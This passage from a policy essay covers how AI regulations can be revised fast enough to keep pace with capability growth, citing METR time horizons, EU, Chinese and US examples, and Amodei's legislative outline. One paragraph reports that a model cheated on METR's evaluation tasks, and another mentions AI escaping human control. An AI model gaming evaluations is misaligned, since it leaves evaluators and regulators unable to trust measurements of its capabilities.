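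| Disclosure of meetings | Álvarez Ugarte's proposal for contacts between officials and companies | Outsiders can see private pressure and lobbying | Small, though officials may become less frank |

US presidents have repeatedly introduced and then abandoned these remedies. Nobody could sue an agency for ignoring the White House's 2007 bulletin on guidance, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute says the Obama administration largely ignored it, although it formally stayed in effect. President Trump's 2019 order went further by requiring agencies to adopt procedures for guidance and put their documents in searchable databases. Thirty-two departments and agencies issued regulations in response. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021 and told them to repeal those regulations.

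The health department explained in unusual detail why it repealed the procedures, arguing that they were a burden and could slow its work. It even objected to putting a notice on each document saying it was guidance and might not have the force of law. The institute thinks the department exaggerated the burden, and the objection to a one-sentence notice supports that view. Having to take comments on every important document is a more serious burden, especially in an emergency.

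Agencies often fail to submit their guidance for legislative review, so the review can place no burden on them in practice. In 2017, Congress's audit office found that bank supervisors should have submitted the leveraged lending guidance they had issued four years earlier. But if Congress does reject a document, the agency cannot reissue it in substantially the same form without a new statute. This could be a serious problem for AI guidance, because a past rejection might prevent an agency from issuing the guidance it needs to respond to a new danger.

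Nobody seems to have properly measured how much time comment procedures add. The available dates suggest that the comment periods themselves explain only a small part of the delay. A period of 60 to 90 days would be 8 to 13 percent of the average of 710 days that the FDA's drug centre took to finalise guidance in the early 2010s. Participants in the EU code had about 60 days in total to comment on three drafts, roughly a fifth of the time between the first plenary meeting and the final text. These figures exclude the time spent reading and answering comments, which is probably longer.

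Researchers could use the health department's short-lived regulation to measure the full burden. They could compare how long divisions other than the FDA took to issue guidance before, during and after the regulation, with the FDA as a control because it had its own procedures throughout. The pandemic would complicate the results, since it led the whole department to issue much more guidance than usual. Researchers could reduce this problem by excluding documents about COVID-19 and comparing only guidance on similar subjects.

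## How can requirements be revised quickly without going stale?

Shortening comment periods would do little to keep requirements current, because they account for little of the delay. The EU's code for general-purpose AI took 238 days from first draft to final text, and another 388 days passed before the AI Office could enforce the underlying duties. How much these delays matter depends on how far AI advances in the meantime.

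### How far AI advances during a delay

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert two hours, not to how long the model works. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

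Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If it keeps growing at a steady rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) during a delay. For the 238 days spent drafting the EU code, that factor is 2^(238 ÷ 129), or about 3.6. The table shows the factor for other delays and for a faster case in which the horizon doubles every 90 days.

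| Delay | Days | Growth if doubling takes 158 days | 129 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI, draft to entry into force | 126 | 1.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.6-fold |
| EU code, first draft to final text | 238 | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 6.3-fold |
| EU code, first draft to enforcement | 626 | 16-fold | 29-fold | 124-fold |
| FDA drug guidance, average from draft to final in the early 2010s | 710 | 23-fold | 45-fold | 237-fold |

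These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. A model with a horizon 45 times as long is not 45 times as dangerous, and the trend may not hold outside the kinds of task METR uses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

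Progress in ordinary work may also be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI's and Google's own work. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those found at OpenAI and 41 times those found at Google. A constant gap would not affect the growth rates in the table, but Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make those rates too high for real work.

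A requirement also keeps ageing after officials adopt it. Suppose they spend 238 days drafting a code and replace it two years after finishing it. By then the first draft is 968 days old, and a horizon that doubles every 129 days has grown about 180-fold. Halving the drafting time would reduce that growth to about 96-fold, but replacing the code after one year would reduce it to about 26-fold. Regulators would therefore gain more from revising often than from drafting fast, unless each revision takes as much work as the original.

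Numerical thresholds, test lists and examples of safeguards need the most frequent revision because they age much faster than other parts of a requirement. For example, a duty to test a model for cyberattack abilities before release makes sense however capable the model is, but the specific tests listed may be too easy within months.

### A binding rule in four months

China wrote binding rules on generative AI faster than the EU wrote its voluntary code, although supporters of soft law often assume that binding rules are slow. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. On 13 July, it and six other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August.

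The month of comments led to a considerably softer final text. The draft would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final version requires effective measures to improve the data and drops the three-month deadline. It also excludes systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

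China gave up more in accountability than in consultation. The agencies did not have to win a legislative vote or publish a detailed response to comments, and no company could ask a court to annul the rules. Critics of the government also had much less freedom to object than in Brussels or Washington. This matters a great deal for rules that require AI companies to uphold "core socialist values", because a vague political duty gives officials wide power over what people can read.

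The rules could also be written quickly partly because they left out details. Companies had to wait until early 2024 for a national technical committee to explain how to test their services, including how many questions to use. In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) analysed policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of China's references to regulatory approaches. This is a strong emphasis on legislation, but Chinese officials evidently use other methods too.

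A democracy could achieve some of this speed without adopting the same politics. A regulator that already has the necessary powers can publish a short binding rule, take comments for a month and leave the technical details for later. In the United States, though, the regulator would have to be ready to defend the rule in court, and preparing that defence can take much longer than writing the rule.

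### Who has to act for a requirement to change?

The Chinese rules are called interim, but they have no expiry date, so they will stay in force until somebody replaces them. Ways of keeping requirements current differ mainly in what prompts a revision and what happens if nobody makes one.

| Design | What prompts a change | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The date arrives | The requirement ends |
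| Review clause | A scheduled report or a regulator's decision | The old text stays in force |
| Power to amend an annex | A regulator's decision | The old list or number stays in force |
| Broad duty with guidance | A regulator's decision | The duty continues, but the guidance ages |
| Capability trigger | A test result | Stricter duties apply automatically, if somebody runs the test |

A legislature can give a requirement an expiry date, so that it ends unless legislators renew it. Before that date, officials report on how the requirement has worked, and the legislature keeps it, changes it or lets it lapse. Congress does this with the fees that drug companies pay the FDA for reviews, authorising them for five years at a time. Each renewal comes with a new agreement between the FDA and the industry, and one of these agreements set the deadline that finally led the FDA to issue the draft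 guidance on software for prescription drugs.

The main danger is that a useful law lapses because of an unrelated dispute. A 2015 US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired at the end of September 2025, during a budget fight in Congress. Legislators restored it temporarily in November. FDA fees are less likely to lapse because drug companies want the agency to have enough staff to review their products. AI developers might have no such interest in renewing a safety duty, and those that opposed it would only need Congress not to act.

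Expiry dates work better for guidance than for duties, because when guidance lapses, the statute behind it still applies and the public loses less protection. A five-year limit on the FDA's 1987 draft on medical software, which stayed in place until 2005, would have forced the agency to decide in 1992 whether to renew it. A regulator could still renew an old text without reading it carefully, but it would have to formally endorse it again.

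A review clause keeps a requirement in force while officials examine it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. California's SB 53 similarly requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions each year from 2027, though the legislature does not have to adopt them.

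Article 56 of the EU's AI Act requires the AI Office to monitor whether codes of practice achieve their objectives and to encourage their revision where appropriate, particularly when new standards appear. The article sets no date for a revision and does not oblige companies that signed the old version to sign the new one.

Reopening the code would therefore mean bargaining with the signatories again. The AI Office might want to add a deadline for reporting agents that misbehave without causing measurable harm, one of the gaps that the summer's incidents exposed. A company could then threaten to withdraw unless the office weakened something else. This may be one reason the Commission has so far supplemented the code with templates and interpretive reports, which it can publish without anyone's signature.

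A review can also produce a good report that nobody acts on. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator either to adopt the recommended change by a set date or to publish its reasons for refusing. They could also require a review after any serious incident, since the next scheduled one may be years away.

A legislature can put a duty in the main text of a law and the technical details in an annex, then let a regulator change the details. The EU AI Act's computation threshold for systemic risk works similarly, although it is in an article rather than an annex. The Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve. It consults experts, adopts the change and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. The change takes effect unless either of them objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

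The Commission can use delegated acts to change parts of the AI Act, but not the essential ones. This is faster than amending the Act through legislation, and elected politicians keep a veto. Even so, the three months for objections alone would take up most of the time in which METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, doubles.

A regulator may keep updating a computation threshold that no longer measures danger well. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. Lowering it would catch more of them, along with many harmless ones. The Commission may instead feel pressure to raise the threshold just to keep its workload manageable.

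### Starting with broad duties

A legislature can avoid technical numbers by imposing a broad duty and leaving the details to guidance or a code, as the EU did for general-purpose models. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system could be revised using companies' experience. The law pushes companies to turn vague requirements into tests and working practices. Regulators, standards bodies and advisory groups collect the companies' findings and pass them to the Commission, which can change the rules or propose a change.

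On this view, some legal uncertainty is useful because it leaves room to work out what a requirement should mean in practice. Regulators who fix the details too early may lock in tests that later turn out to be poor. The researchers still regard legal certainty as the long-term aim. They acknowledge the drawbacks of uncertainty, citing studies in which it made companies hesitate to invest and left them unevenly prepared to comply.

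The argument depends on someone collecting the lessons and acting on them. Cortez's history of medical software shows how long a regulator can leave a provisional policy unrevised. A broad duty also gives the regulator a lot of discretion, and a company that disagrees may have to risk a fine to find out what the law means.

Several recent proposals would add detail to requirements as knowledge grows. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported laws that mostly required companies to publish information about their safety practices. In a later essay, he argued that the risks had become clear enough for stricter rules, and that the government should require technical testing of the most advanced models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The earlier disclosures should help regulators write those tests by showing what companies already measure.

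This approach can fail if the detailed rules arrive before anyone can apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to a 2026 OpenAI framework. Some of the framework's most important duties, such as evaluations of severe risks, depend on earlier steps that it does not spell out. A legislature that required the evaluations immediately might get reports that nobody could compare.

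*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes letting private organisations work out the details of regulation. The government would set the required result, such as hiring software that does not discriminate, and license private regulators that could show they achieved it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to develop better ways of checking AI systems and could change their methods without a new law, while elected officials would still decide the goal.

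Clark works at Anthropic, but the proposal dates from 2019, before Anthropic existed. The proposal's weak point is that companies would choose and pay their own regulators, which gives lenient regulators a commercial advantage. The government is supposed to prevent this by auditing results. Such audits are feasible for hiring, where officials can count who gets a job, but a private regulator could be far too lenient about catastrophic risks for years before anything went wrong.

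### Requirements that tighten as models improve

Capability triggers avoid some of the delay because officials decide in advance which ability to measure, how to measure it, and what duties follow when a model reaches a set threshold. Developers test each new model, and if it reaches the threshold, the stricter duties apply without a new rule. The FDA's predetermined change control plans use a similar idea for individual medical devices, but there a good test result allows the company to release an update.

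*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, aims to influence when developers build AI above a specified capability level. It suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules before an international agreement. Others want the companies to agree on a pace themselves. A September text on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a framework that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. Its signatories did not see this as a replacement for government action. Such an agreement would carry the antitrust risks of any joint slowdown.

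All of these plans need a measurement that people can trust. Suppose a law required stronger security for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The model would have been below the legal threshold by the first figure and far above it by the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable.

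Estimates of AI capabilities can be unreliable even without cheating. METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of the 228 tasks were long enough to test it properly. In January, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, but they found that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

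A law could apply the stricter duties whenever evaluators cannot rule out that a model has passed the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to help improve the tests. But it would be unfair to impose expensive duties on a harmless model only because the test was poor, so the law should let developers present other evidence.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combined several of these designs in an outline of a US law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises its five elements:

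- A company would assess a frontier model's risks whenever it started training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
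- Models above certain capability thresholds could not go into training or use unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period, the most unusual element, is meant to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Most of the other designs try to make regulators faster, but this one would also slow down part of the industry.

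At METR's doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon grows by about 40 to 60 percent in 60 to 90 days. Judging by the EU's experience, no regulator could rewrite a code in that time, but evaluators could learn a lot about a new model. METR says its time horizon evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks each. The wait would leave time for several such evaluations and for an agency to decide whether the company should wait longer.

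Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments, so Anthropic could end them as it ended its earlier pause commitments.

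Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. If AI were six generations away from escaping human control, waiting 14 days per generation would gain only 84 days, while the legal waiting period would gain 12 to 18 months. Even that may be too generous, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do, and objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that they will too.

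The outline would also be hard to apply in borderline cases. An agency would need to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one, which raises the measurement problem again. It would have to separate research that improves capabilities from safety and security work, which Anthropic still allows with a new model during its 14-day wait. Much AI research could plausibly count as either. Evaluators inside the company could check how staff used the model, but they might settle disputes in private, as bank examiners did with leveraged loans.

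Amodei proposes letting states go further than federal law in case the federal law goes stale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his argument that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability for harm. If Congress failed to update the law, a state could still respond to a new danger, and courts could still consider whether a company had taken reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. But developers might face several sets of requirements at once, and courts would judge their conduct only after something had gone wrong.

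Other critics object to Anthropic's influence over its own regulation. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argued in September, before the outline appeared, that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, put the company on the defensive, according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the latest proposals had met "a chilly reception" outside the company. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier would spare small competitors, but Anthropic could still benefit if the required tests resembled the ones it already runs. Congress could reduce that advantage by having the agency, not the companies, choose the tests and replace them when models outgrow them.
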